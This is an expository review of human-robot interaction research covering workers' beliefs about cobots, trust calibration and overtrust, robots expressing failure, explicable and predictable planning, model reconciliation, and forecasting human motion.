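Sauppé and Mutlu (2015), in *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, interviewed 17 people at three American manufacturers that had each owned a Baxter robot for four to eight months. One company moulded plastic parts, one made electrical connectors and one made office furniture. Six interviewees were managers, eight were maintenance staff and three were operators, who worked beside the robot and dealt with its common mistakes.

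The operators called Baxter a "work partner" or a friend, and one sometimes wrote on her time sheet that it "was not a team player today". Maintenance staff and managers described the same kind of robot much as they would any other machine, calling it "monotonous" and "error prone".

Sauppé and Mutlu attribute the difference to what each group had experienced. Early demonstrations had given managers and maintenance staff high expectations, but they then found that the robot couldn't sense its surroundings quickly and reliably, so they had to arrange everything around it precisely. The operators knew little about the reasons for this arrangement and may have kept their first impressions.

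The operators' beliefs were partly wrong but still useful. One suspected the robot of beeping on purpose, because it stopped whenever she turned to look. Yet she could tell without looking up when something was wrong, just from the sounds. A long silence could mean that the whole work cell had shut down, and other sounds could mean that the robot was misplacing objects or reaching for ones that hadn't arrived. She based her predictions on these patterns, so her mistaken idea about the robot's motives hardly affected them. Maintenance staff knew more about how the robot worked, but they often couldn't tell why a cell had stopped either. Several wanted the robot to explain the fault aloud.

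The Baxter robot's screen shows a pair of eyes that follow the path of its arms. One manager said the eyes helped new employees understand where the robot would go next, and a maintenance worker said they made it seem smart, "Like he knows what he's doing." But the eyes are only a picture, and someone who took them for working cameras might expect the robot to notice a hand in its way. Sauppé and Mutlu warn that making a robot more sociable can create false expectations that put workers at risk.

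Only three operators took part, and many of the most vivid remarks came from one of them. Many cobots are plain arms without a face, so their operators may become less attached to them. The finding that people's beliefs depend on their jobs is probably more reliable, since earlier studies of hospital robots also found differences between groups of staff.

### First impressions, descriptions and failures

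A robot's appearance can be a poor guide to its behaviour. When five people looked at the robot HERB, each expected it to reach in a different way. In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa studied robots' speed and speech and found that people may overlook a real improvement in what a robot can do, or overestimate its abilities.

People's trust in a robot also depends on what they hear about it beforehand and whether they can make sense of its failures. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (2023), participants read different descriptions of an industrial robot and then solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with it, in which players move discs between pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. After three faultless puzzles, the robot made a mistake. For some participants it indicated a wrong but legal position,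 which looks like bad planning. For others it broke the rule about disc size. The description and the type of failure affected different facets of trust, so a single trust score could hide what had changed.

Failures don't always lower trust. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* reports that people's trust ratings fell after a block of trials without errors, rose after a failure, and then rose again, which the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps people were responding to something other than the robot's performance, such as growing familiarity with the task.

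### Why the measures disagree

The most direct way to measure someone's mental model of a robot is to show them a new situation, ask what the robot will do, and compare their answer with what the robot does. A worker may know that the gearbox arm turns the housing after the fourth bolt. Asking what the arm will do if that bolt is missing shows whether the worker also understands that it counts bolts. Questionnaires are quicker, but they record people's opinions about the robot and about themselves. Researchers can also observe behaviour, such as how close people stand to the robot.

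In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, Lee and See (2004) explain why people's opinions of a machine can differ from how they use it. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour that also depends on a person's workload, self-confidence and available time. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

The ten participants in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) were significantly more willing to trust a robot with simple tasks than to work with it, apparently because they doubted it could read their intentions. People can also act as if they trust a robot more than they do. In a game described in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, people could take a visible brick of the highest value, but in about 30% of cases they took a hidden brick that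 a humanoid robot had pointed to. The researchers attributed this to trust or overtrust, but acknowledged that people might have been trying to be kind to the robot.

### Does watching a robot teach people to predict it?

Workers may watch the same robot for months, so it would help if watching taught them to predict it. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), tested this with videos of a robot, HERB, reaching for a bottle. They divided the table into 15 positions, showed 25 people reaches to 13 of them, and asked the viewers to learn how the robot moved. Before and after this training, the viewers pictured how HERB would reach in each of six situations and chose the closest match from three videos.

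Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77% after training. It was then highest, at 84%, in situations shown in the training videos. It didn't improve for the two positions at the limits of the task, which the training had left out.

Another 24 people watched a less natural version of HERB that relied more on its shoulder and less on its wrist. Training raised their accuracy from 34%, about what random guessing would achieve, to only 48%. When a test included the natural reach as an option, people chose it 48% of the time even after training, and chose the kind of reach they had just been watching 43% of the time. People who saw 21 training examples did no better than those who saw 13, and people who saw 29 did worse.

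*Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) offers a possible explanation from classroom research. The training was largely repetition, but learners also need contrasting examples, which here would mean seeing motions the robot doesn't make.

Dragan and Srinivasa then asked 16 people to stand beside the real HERB, as close as they could while feeling confident that its arm wouldn't hit them during a reach. On average, they stood about 84 cm away before training and 19 cm closer afterwards. Their ratings of how comfortable they would be working beside the robot hardly changed (6.52 out of 7 before and 6.56 after), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference.

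After training, eight of the 16 people stood too close to the robot's arm. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it discourages overtrust. That is possible, but people may have learned the arm's reach quite well and simply left no margin. The instructions had asked them to get as close as they could, and their average position after training was almost exactly the safe distance. If people aim for the exact edge of the safe area and make small errors, about half will stand too close. In a factory, the protective separation distance provides the margin.

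### Matching trust to what the robot can do

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argue that designers should aim for appropriate trust, which may mean less trust than people have now. People who trust automation too much misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, didn't intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

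Lee and See judge how appropriate trust is in three ways:

- **Calibration** is how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do.
- **Resolution** is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes.
- **Specificity** is whether trust follows the ability of a particular function, or the machine's ability at a particular moment, instead of the machine's ability overall.

Suppose the gearbox arm drops 1% of dry brackets and 30% of oily ones, and a tenth of the brackets are oily. In 1,000 brackets it will drop 9 dry ones and 30 oily ones, a success rate of about 96%. A worker who expects it to succeed 96% of the time is well calibrated overall, but trusts it far too much with oily brackets. A worker with more specific trust, who trusts the arm less with oily brackets, could watch only those 100 and be ready for 30 of the 39 drops.

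To reach that point, the worker needs the right information. Lee and See describe three bases for trust: how well the machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. A record of 96% gives the worker only the first. Someone who also knows that the gripper holds parts by friction could expect trouble with oily parts before seeing the robot drop one.

People who are inclined to trust automation may still be good at noticing its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say the idea needs more investigation.

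### Following a robot that has already been wrong

In the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots, Robinette, Li and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke to test whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing how it behaved in an ordinary task (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

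Smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, although exit signs marked the way they had come in. They followed it regardless of how it had performed earlier. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

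The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure to people under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may also shift responsibility onto the robot.

One objection is that the volunteers may have been trusting the university more than the robot. They knew they were in an experiment and could reasonably have assumed that nobody would lead them into a real fire. Wagner, who worked on the original study, acknowledges in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that this knowledge makes it difficult to stage a convincing emergency.

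But people were more sceptical in simulations, where they were in no danger. Wagner reports an online experiment in which a robot either escorted people to an exit or pointed them towards another robot. Some people also saw a crowd running the other way. The table shows how many followed the robot.

| What people had seen | Robot escorts them | Robot points the way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
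| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

People trusted the robot less in the simulation than in the smoke-filled building, so laboratories probably don't simply inflate trust. Real smoke may make people more compliant, or a robot standing in front of them may be harder to refuse. Wagner's group has had mixed results confirming its simulation findings with physical robots, and Wagner notes that people's recorded movements often conflict with what they say they did. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) adds that the evacuation research had not established how much the results depend on people's earlier attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency or how human the robot looks.

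A later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), tested 112 people, some alone and some in groups, by setting off a smoke alarm without warning during what seemed to be another study. About 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This is better evidence of compliance than of overtrust, because following a robot is a mistake only if people have reason to doubt it.

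The original result is a serious warning for anyone designing an evacuation robot, but it applies less to factories, because a worker who has watched a robot arm for a thousand cycles has far more evidence for judging it than a visitor who has met a robot only once before a fire emergency.

### Robots that show what they can't do

Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016). The failure alone may not make the malfunction clear. If a robot arm reaches for a heavy cup and stops, an onlooker can't tell whether the cup is too heavy, the software has crashed or the arm is waiting for permission.

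Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, had a robot act out the movement it couldn't complete. The hand stays on the cup while the elbow rises, as if straining to lift it. To find this movement, the planning software minimizes a cost:

c = −Σ<sub>b</sub> |u<sub>b</sub>| |v| (cos θ<sub>b</sub>)<sup>k</sup>

Here v is the movement the hand should have made, u<sub>b</sub> is the movement of another body part b, such as the elbow or shoulder, and θ<sub>b</sub> is the angle between the two. The cost is lowest when the other parts move a long way in the direction the hand should have gone. A larger k makes direction matter more. With k = 3, the value Kwon and colleagues used for the videos, an elbow movement at 30° to v counts 65% as much as an equally long movement along v. The software also favours smooth paths and rules out collisions.

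In early tests, people preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, repeated three times. In the main study, 120 people watched online videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements, and half saw the robot repeatedly reach for the object and back away. Of those who saw the new movements, 95% picked the correct goal, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated reaches. They also ranked the actual cause of the failure higher, at about second on average instead of about third.

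People who compared both versions rated the robot with the new movements as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it. Their higher trust may be justified, since a robot that reveals its limits is easier to work with. But it would be a bad sign if they then gave it heavier loads. Kwon and colleagues hoped that such movements would help people judge what a robot can do on other tasks, but didn't test this. Someone who has seen the robot fail to lift a full cup may still not know whether it could lift a half-full one, though a spoken explanation could give the weight limit.

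The method works only when something stops the hand from moving an object to its goal, so a robot can't use it to express a failure to grasp or see an object. The robot also has to detect that it has failed. An arm that mistakes an oily bracket for a dry one will lift it with no sign of difficulty until the bracket slips.

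## Can a robot make a whole plan easy to anticipate?

A worker who knows what the gearbox arm can do may not know the order in which it will fetch brackets, turn the housing and tighten bolts. An efficient order can look senseless to someone who lacks the robot's information. The robot can follow the plan the worker expects, start with steps that reveal the rest, or tell the worker the facts that make its plan sensible. Each method has helped people in small studies but depends on knowing what the person believes, which is hard to learn outside a laboratory.

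### Following the plan the person expects

In explicable planning, the robot gives up some efficiency to stay close to what the person expects. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, look for the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × dist(π, π<sub>H</sub>)

Here π<sub>H</sub> is the plan the person expects, dist measures how far the robot's plan departs from it, and α sets how much a departure matters.

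Suppose a robot has to stack three gearbox covers that look identical. Two light ones are already stacked, and a heavy one lies beside them. A worker would expect the robot to put the third cover on top. But if lifting the heavy cover takes 5 units of effort and lifting a light one takes 1, the robot would use less effort by moving both light covers onto the heavy one. If each unexpected move adds 1 to the distance, the easier plan scores 2 + 2α and the expected plan scores 5. The robot therefore lifts the heavy cover only if α is above 1.5.

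Because nobody can observe π<sub>H</sub> directly, Zhang and colleagues use people's interpretations of plans to estimate the distance. People label each action in a plan with the task it seems to serve, such as collecting or storing a part. An action that seems to serve no task counts as inexplicable. Software learns to predict these labels for new plans, and the planner favours plans with few inexplicable actions.

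In one test, a real robot built towers from heavy and light blocks that looked the same. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight problems. They could assign a task to 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the most efficient plans. They rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the most efficient ones 6.92. In a separate simulation with a rover, plans that were easier to follow took about 6.5% more steps on average.

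In the tower problems, the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary work. Viewers also labelled actions they had already seen, so the result shows that the plans made sense as they unfolded, but not that viewers could predict what came next. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls a plan explicable if it matches any plan the person would expect, but predictable only if its early steps narrow down how it could continue.

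### Starting with the step that gives away the rest

Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, work on the early steps. Legible motion reveals a goal, but here the person already knows the goal and needs to know the order of the remaining steps. They call a plan t-predictable if someone who has seen its first t actions can guess all the others. The probability of guessing correctly is

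P<sub>t</sub> = exp(−βc(rest)) / Σ exp(−βc(r))

The term c(rest) is the cost of the robot's remaining actions, and the sum runs over every possible way r of finishing the task from the same point. A larger β means the observer expects more efficient behaviour. The robot picks the plan with the highest P<sub>t</sub>.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to collect one item from each of three shelves. The near shelf is 1 m straight ahead. The left and right shelves are each 5 m from the near one and 8 m from each other, so the robot starts about 5.7 m from both. With β = 1 per metre, the formula gives these results:

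| Order of shelves | Total distance | Probability of guessing the rest after one stop |
|---|---|---|
| Near, left, right | 14.0 m | 0.50 |
| Left, near, right | 15.7 m | 0.95 |

If the robot stops at the near shelf first, it could equally well go left or right next. If it starts with the left shelf, it can finish in 10 m by visiting the near shelf and then the right one, while the reverse order takes 13 m. Starting on the left adds 12% to the robot's travel, but it lets a worker who wants to restock the right-hand shelf be fairly sure that the robot will come there last.

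Like the legibility formula, this one ignores the cost of the steps already taken, so it doesn't discourage a strange beginning. This mattered in an online experiment in which 200 people watched robots visit five or six targets on a screen. Each person saw zero, one or two stops and then predicted the rest of the route. Each of the three robots planned for an observer who had seen a different number of stops (zero, one or two), and the one that planned for zero took the shortest route.

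People's accuracy followed the formula, with a correlation of 0.87 across layouts and conditions. They generally did best with the robot that planned for the number of stops they had seen. But when people had seen two stops, the robot that planned for two had no significant advantage over the one that planned for one, and some people found its first moves misleading. One person who had seen fewer stops wrote of wanting to beat the robot against a wall.

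So the best plan depends on when the worker has to predict it. If the worker must prepare before the robot sets off, the shortest route is better than one whose first stop helps predict the rest.

Fisac and colleagues then ran a study in which 14 people each steered a toy robot by smartphone and had to reach a larger, autonomous robot's third, fourth and fifth stops before it did. People succeeded significantly more often when the larger robot planned its route to be predictable after one observed stop than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred the predictable robot. This is the best evidence for any of the three methods, because people had to act on a forecast. The layouts were also fairer. Fisac and colleagues had chosen the layouts in their earlier online experiment for a large theoretical gain, but this time they included some where online participants had predicted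 the shortest route better.

### Telling the person the missing fact

Sometimes the robot's best plan is much better than the expected one, and it makes more sense to correct the person's beliefs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this model reconciliation. Their planner compares the robot's model of the task with the person's and looks for the smallest explanation E, a set of corrections, such that

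C(π*, M<sub>H</sub> + E) = C*(M<sub>H</sub> + E)

M<sub>H</sub> is what the person believes about the robot and its task, and π* is the robot's best plan. The left side is the cost of that plan under the person's corrected beliefs, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan under those beliefs. When the two are equal, the person has no reason to expect a better plan.

Their example uses Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to carry a box between two warehouse shelves. It picks up the box, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the box down. A worker who thinks Fetch could drive with its arm out sees the tucking as wasted time. The worker doesn't know that Fetch must tuck its arm and lower its torso before driving, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. Learning that the arm must be tucked is enough to make the plan look right.

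That explanation may stop working if the worker later learns that the torso must be down but not that tucking lowers it, because the plan will then seem to lack a step. Telling the worker the other two facts at the start would have avoided this, but the explanation would have been longer. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore distinguish the shortest explanation that works now from the shortest one that will still work after any further corrections.

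Finding either can take a long time, because ten differences between the models can form 1,024 combinations. In one block-stacking problem, finding the shortest explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

In a later paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people explain plans this way themselves. They gave 22 people a map of a disaster site, a robot's route, and a teammate's outdated map to correct. The 12 with no limit on length mostly marked every difference between the maps. Most of the 10 who had to be brief marked only the smallest set of differences that justified the route.

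In a second study, 27 people played a commander who had an outdated map and had to judge whether the robot's route was the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Across 12 maps, people who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the route correctly.

This shows that people can use such corrections, but under very favourable conditions. The researchers had drawn the outdated maps, so the software knew exactly where each person's map was wrong. The participants also saw the whole route and judged its quality, which is easier than predicting the route.

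People also have to believe a robot's explanations. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that many participants doubted the robot's explanations of its actions. It worked better when the robot told participants what to do, and this kept their trust. Some doubt is reasonable because, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out, a planner free to contradict its own model could generate convincing but false explanations.

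### What an expected plan costs

The robot can also combine a partly expected plan with a shorter explanation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, do this by minimising

|E| + α × (C(π) − C*)

|E| is the number of facts in the explanation, and C(π) − C* is how much more the plan costs than the robot's best one. In this formula a larger α makes the robot less willing to accept a worse plan, whereas in Zhang's formula it makes the robot more willing.

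In one demonstration, rubble in a damaged building blocked the route a robot's commander expected it to take. The robot could either clear a different corridor and explain one fact, or use a newly opened passage and explain three. Even the route closest to the commander's expectations needed some explanation, because the expected one was blocked.

The study with 27 commanders gives a rough idea of the prices involved:

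| Plan | Average number of facts to explain | Average cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the person expects | 0 | 16 |

Meeting expectations fully almost tripled the plan's cost. These averages come from different sets of maps, so the thresholds they give for α are only illustrative. If they described a single problem, the formula would select the expected plan for α below about 0.13, the compromise up to 0.5, and the best plan above that.

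The compromise did less well with the commanders than the table suggests. They asked for explanations of it about as often as of the robot's best plan, since both looked inefficient on their maps. They asked less often about the expected plan, but still about a third of the time, probably because finding the best route on a map takes effort and a wrong answer was penalized more heavily than a question. As Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge, the formula includes the number of facts the robot has to convey but not the effort of checking a plan. On a factory floor, that effort may well be the larger burden, because a worker has to stop fitting bolts to study the robot's plan.

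The penalty for sending a message can also change the robot's route. In an example from *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), most actions carry a penalty of 10. If the penalty for a message is 1, the robot takes its best route and explains it. Raising that penalty to 100 makes the robot switch to a plan that may be worse but needs less explanation.

A compromise seems most useful for a temporary mismatch. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that when a software update lets a robot perform complex new manoeuvres, it could introduce a few at a time and otherwise behave as before. The robot loses some efficiency for a while, but its coworkers don't have to relearn everything at once.

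### Teaching a robot's priorities by example

Explaining each plan separately becomes tedious if the same priorities lie behind all of them. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tried to teach people those priorities in advance. They describe a robot's objective as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from others, and θ* stands for the robot's actual weights. From a large set of situations, their software chooses the examples E<sub>1</sub>, …, E<sub>n</sub> that maximise

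P(θ* | the robot's behaviour in E<sub>1</sub>, …, E<sub>n</sub>)

An example in which the gearbox arm reaches past a worker's hand would show how much speed it gives up to keep its distance. A reach across an empty bench would be a poor example, because the arm might move the same way whether it was programmed to prioritize speed or distance.

Huang and colleagues showed people examples of a simulated self-driving car's driving, then asked them to pick its likely path from four options in each of six new traffic situations. The score combined accuracy with confidence. The best teaching method assumed that people rule out a possible set of priorities for the car only when those priorities would have produced a visibly different path. It did significantly better than a method that assumed people infer perfectly and so showed just one example, but not significantly better than showing eight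 randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

This seems to be because people generalised too far. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. They were worse at predicting merges behind another car than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues therefore added examples until people had seen every strategy. This version did beat random examples, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, with no correction for multiple comparisons). Showing every strategy through randomly chosen examples was not enough.

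This is weak evidence for the selection method. The lesson about one-sided examples is more convincing, and it fits the earlier finding that people learned little about an unnatural way of reaching from repeated videos of the robot HERB. A new worker should probably see the arm both wait for a hand and keep moving past one, with an obvious difference between the two cases.

### Finding out what the person believes

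All these methods need a model of the person. Zhang's planner learned from about 15,000 samples, generated by relabelling the objects in 23 hand-made problems. Fisac's formula assumes that people expect short routes, which is reasonable for dots on a map but less so for an arm, since people had five different expectations of HERB. Model reconciliation takes the person's beliefs as given, and Huang's method assumes that people already know which features matter to the robot.

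Beliefs also differ between people and change during the job. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) accounts for how the robot's own actions change a person's beliefs. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that work for several possible sets of beliefs when the robot doesn't know which one a person holds. A simpler approach, in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), is to list the actions each user would expect next and explain any action not on the list. Someone who ordered the robot to clean the kitchen needs no explanation when it drives there, but a housemate might.

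Researchers are now trying to get this information from conversation, using language models. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the robot is right. Its system tries to jointly minimise the person's error in predicting the robot's behaviour and the robot's error in predicting the person's. If the person objects, or does something the robot didn't predict, the system uses a language model to identify which of them lacks a fact. The paper proposes testing the system on the preparations for a dinner party, but reports no results.

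Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a working version for a wheelchair-mounted arm. A user might ask why it can't grasp the "greenish cup". A language model matches the phrase to the robot's list of known objects, then checks whether the arm can already do the action, whether its cameras have located the cup, and whether some unmet condition blocks the action. The system then explains any mismatch it finds. If the user objects, for example that a drawer recorded as open is actually closed, the system corrects its record.

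They tested it on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every case where the robot had failed to find an object, and 79% of cases where a condition was unmet. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's database, such as a kitchen cabinet stored under its IKEA product name, which the model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. The language model was small, so a stronger one might not need the dictionary.

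Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help users predict the arm. The system also detects a mistaken belief only when someone asks a question that reveals it. A worker who wrongly expects an arm to stop for a hand has no reason to ask beforehand whether it will.

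## How does a robot predict a person who is also adapting to it?

A worker who wrongly expects a robot arm to stop may put a hand in front of it, so the arm's software has to predict the worker too. It tracks the worker's body, forecasts the next second or so of movement, estimates which step of the job the worker is on, and changes the arm's plan accordingly. But the worker may do something different after seeing the arm change course. In crowds, robots did much better when their software accounted for people's reactions.

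### From a camera image to a new path

Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, built a complete system of this kind for a robot arm that moves objects from one place to another. A camera records colour and depth. Software finds the person's hand in the colour image and uses the depth image to calculate its 3D position. A neural network then predicts the hand's next few positions from its last few.

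At each step of the forecast, the arm's planner looks for a plane that separates the predicted hand from the whole arm, with a safety margin. Every plan must also end with the arm at rest. If the arm and the person collide, the arm should already have stopped, so it adds no energy of its own. The planner repeats this process as new images arrive.

Many experiments use easier ways to track people, such as reflective markers or a coloured glove, which a factory might struggle to get everyone to wear.

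### Three ways to forecast a reach

The simplest way for a robot to predict where a worker's hand will go is to assume that it will keep its present speed and direction. This requires no other knowledge of the worker and is accurate enough for a few hundredths of a second. It fails over longer periods because people slow down as they near what they are reaching for. If a hand is 20 cm from a tray of bolts and moving toward it at 1 m/s, the forecast for half a second later puts the hand 30 cm past the tray.

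Bayesian goal inference starts from a list of things the worker might want. It reverses the roles in the theory of legible motion, so that the robot is now the one watching. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, update the probability of each goal g after every movement:

P(g | all movement so far) ∝ P(latest movement | g) × P(g | earlier movement)

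The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood of a movement is proportional to exp(βV), where V is higher the closer the movement brings the person to g. The number β again sets how efficiently the software assumes the person will act. If β is 0, the software treats every movement as equally likely.

Suppose there are bolts to the right of a worker's hand and a bracket to the left. The software classifies each small movement as right, straight or left. Moving straight scores 1 point less than the best move, moving the wrong way scores 2 points less, and β is 1.

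| Movement | Likelihood if reaching for the bolts | Likelihood if reaching for the bracket | Likelihood if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Straight | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Left | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If both parts seem equally likely at first, one hand movement to the right raises the probability of the bolts from 0.50 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. If the assembly sequence already puts that probability at 0.90 before the hand moves, a single movement to the left lowers it only to 0.55. This higher starting estimate helps when the worker's hand wavers, but it delays the correct forecast when the worker skips a step.

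Learned models such as Lopez's neural network don't need a list of goals. They can pick up how hands curve and slow down, but may do badly with movements missing from their training recordings. A learned forecast of the hand's path is probably more useful than a list of goals for avoiding a collision in the next half second. Goal inference is more useful for deciding which part the robot should fetch.

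### Guessing which job comes next

Liu and colleagues tested whether such guesses help a team. In their online experiment, 196 people worked with virtual robots. Each person clicked on jobs scattered around a screen, and a cartoon figure travelled to each one. Some jobs needed the person and the robot to be there together.

Each participant worked with three robots. The first made a plan at the start and revised it only when it had to. The second replanned each time the person reached a job. The third, a predictive robot, replanned while the person was still on the way. It received the job the person had clicked on for half the participants, and had to infer it from the figure's movement for the rest.

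The robot that replanned on arrival finished 0.52 seconds sooner than the one with the fixed plan. Inferring the goal in advance saved a further 0.47 seconds, and knowing it saved 0.69. The robot that inferred the goal was wrong roughly 27% of the time but kept most of the benefit, because it could correct its plan as the figure moved. It also went for the same job as the person less often, in 8.6% of cases compared with 18.1% for the robot with the fixed plan.

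These savings don't show how much the robots helped people plan, because the clock stopped while participants chose their next job. If a robot's changes of plan made them think for longer, the delay didn't count. Liu and colleagues also picked layouts in which they expected the predictive robot to behave differently from the one that replanned on arrival. They note that this sort of adaptation may not help in manufacturing where the schedule is fixed in advance, a setting in which people have preferred robots to take the lead.

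### When the person stops fitting the model

Goal inference works poorly when the worker wants neither part. If the hand wavers from side to side, the two probabilities stay near 0.5, but the software still predicts a reach for one of the parts.

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) deal with this by estimating β as the person moves. They read a low β as a sign that the robot's model is missing something, such as an obstacle that only the person can see, whereas other researchers had often read it as a sign that the person was irrational.

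Suppose the gearbox worker is due to fetch the bolts. The software compares the "bolts" column of the table, where β is 1, with the last column, where β is 0, and starts with even odds on each. Three movements to the right raise its confidence in the model to 0.89. The worker then turns left to catch a rolling washer, which the model doesn't include. Confidence drops to 0.68 after one movement to the left, 0.37 after two and 0.14 after three. Over those three movements, the software's probability that the next movement will be to the right falls from 0.63 to 0.38, close to the 0.33 of a pure guess, so the arm has to leave room on both sides.

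The real system considers about ten values of β and gives less weight to older movements, so confidence can recover. Its planner rejects any point on the robot's route where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. Checking each moment separately can slightly understate the risk of the whole route. Ten moments with a 0.9% risk each would all pass, though their combined risk could be as high as 9%. Frequent replanning reduces the problem, since the robot never has to follow a route to the end.

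Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying past each one. They compared the adjustable version with one whose confidence in its model was always high and one whose confidence was always low. When people walked straight to a goal included in the drone's model, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the adjustable version generally kept farther away from them than either of the others and also arrived sooner. The low-confidence version was no safer than the high-confidence one in this case. When people headed for a destination that wasn't in the model, the three kept similar distances, but the adjustable version was several seconds faster.

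The recorded walkers couldn't react to the simulated drone. The model also assumes that people don't react to the robot, which may be reasonable for a small drone overhead but is much less reasonable for a robot arm that reaches across someone's workbench.

### Trying it in assembly work

*Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) reports the best-known test at close quarters. Participants did a shared task with a robot that planned its motion around them and with one that always took the shortest path.

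| Measure | Change with the adaptive robot |
|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | 5.57% shorter |
| Time when both were moving | 19.9% more |
| Human idle time | 2.96% less |
| Robot idle time | 17.3% less |
| Distance between person and robot | 15.1% greater |

People also felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot, and were more satisfied with it as a teammate. The team got faster while staying farther apart, probably because the shortest path kept bringing the arm into the person's way. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of predicting the person well from the benefit of keeping clear of where people usually work.

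Unhelkar and colleagues (2018) applied prediction to a car-assembly robot that moves along a single axis. The robot forecasts human motion and plans when to be at each point as well as which points to pass through, rather than relying on a complete stop whenever someone enters the shared area. Because it can't steer around anyone, timing is nearly all it can change. Suppose it is 3 m from a crossing point and moving at 0.5 m/s, and a worker will be in the way between 5 and 7 seconds from now. The robot would arrive after 6 seconds and have to stop. If it slows to 0.375 m/s immediately, it arrives after 8 seconds and can keep moving.

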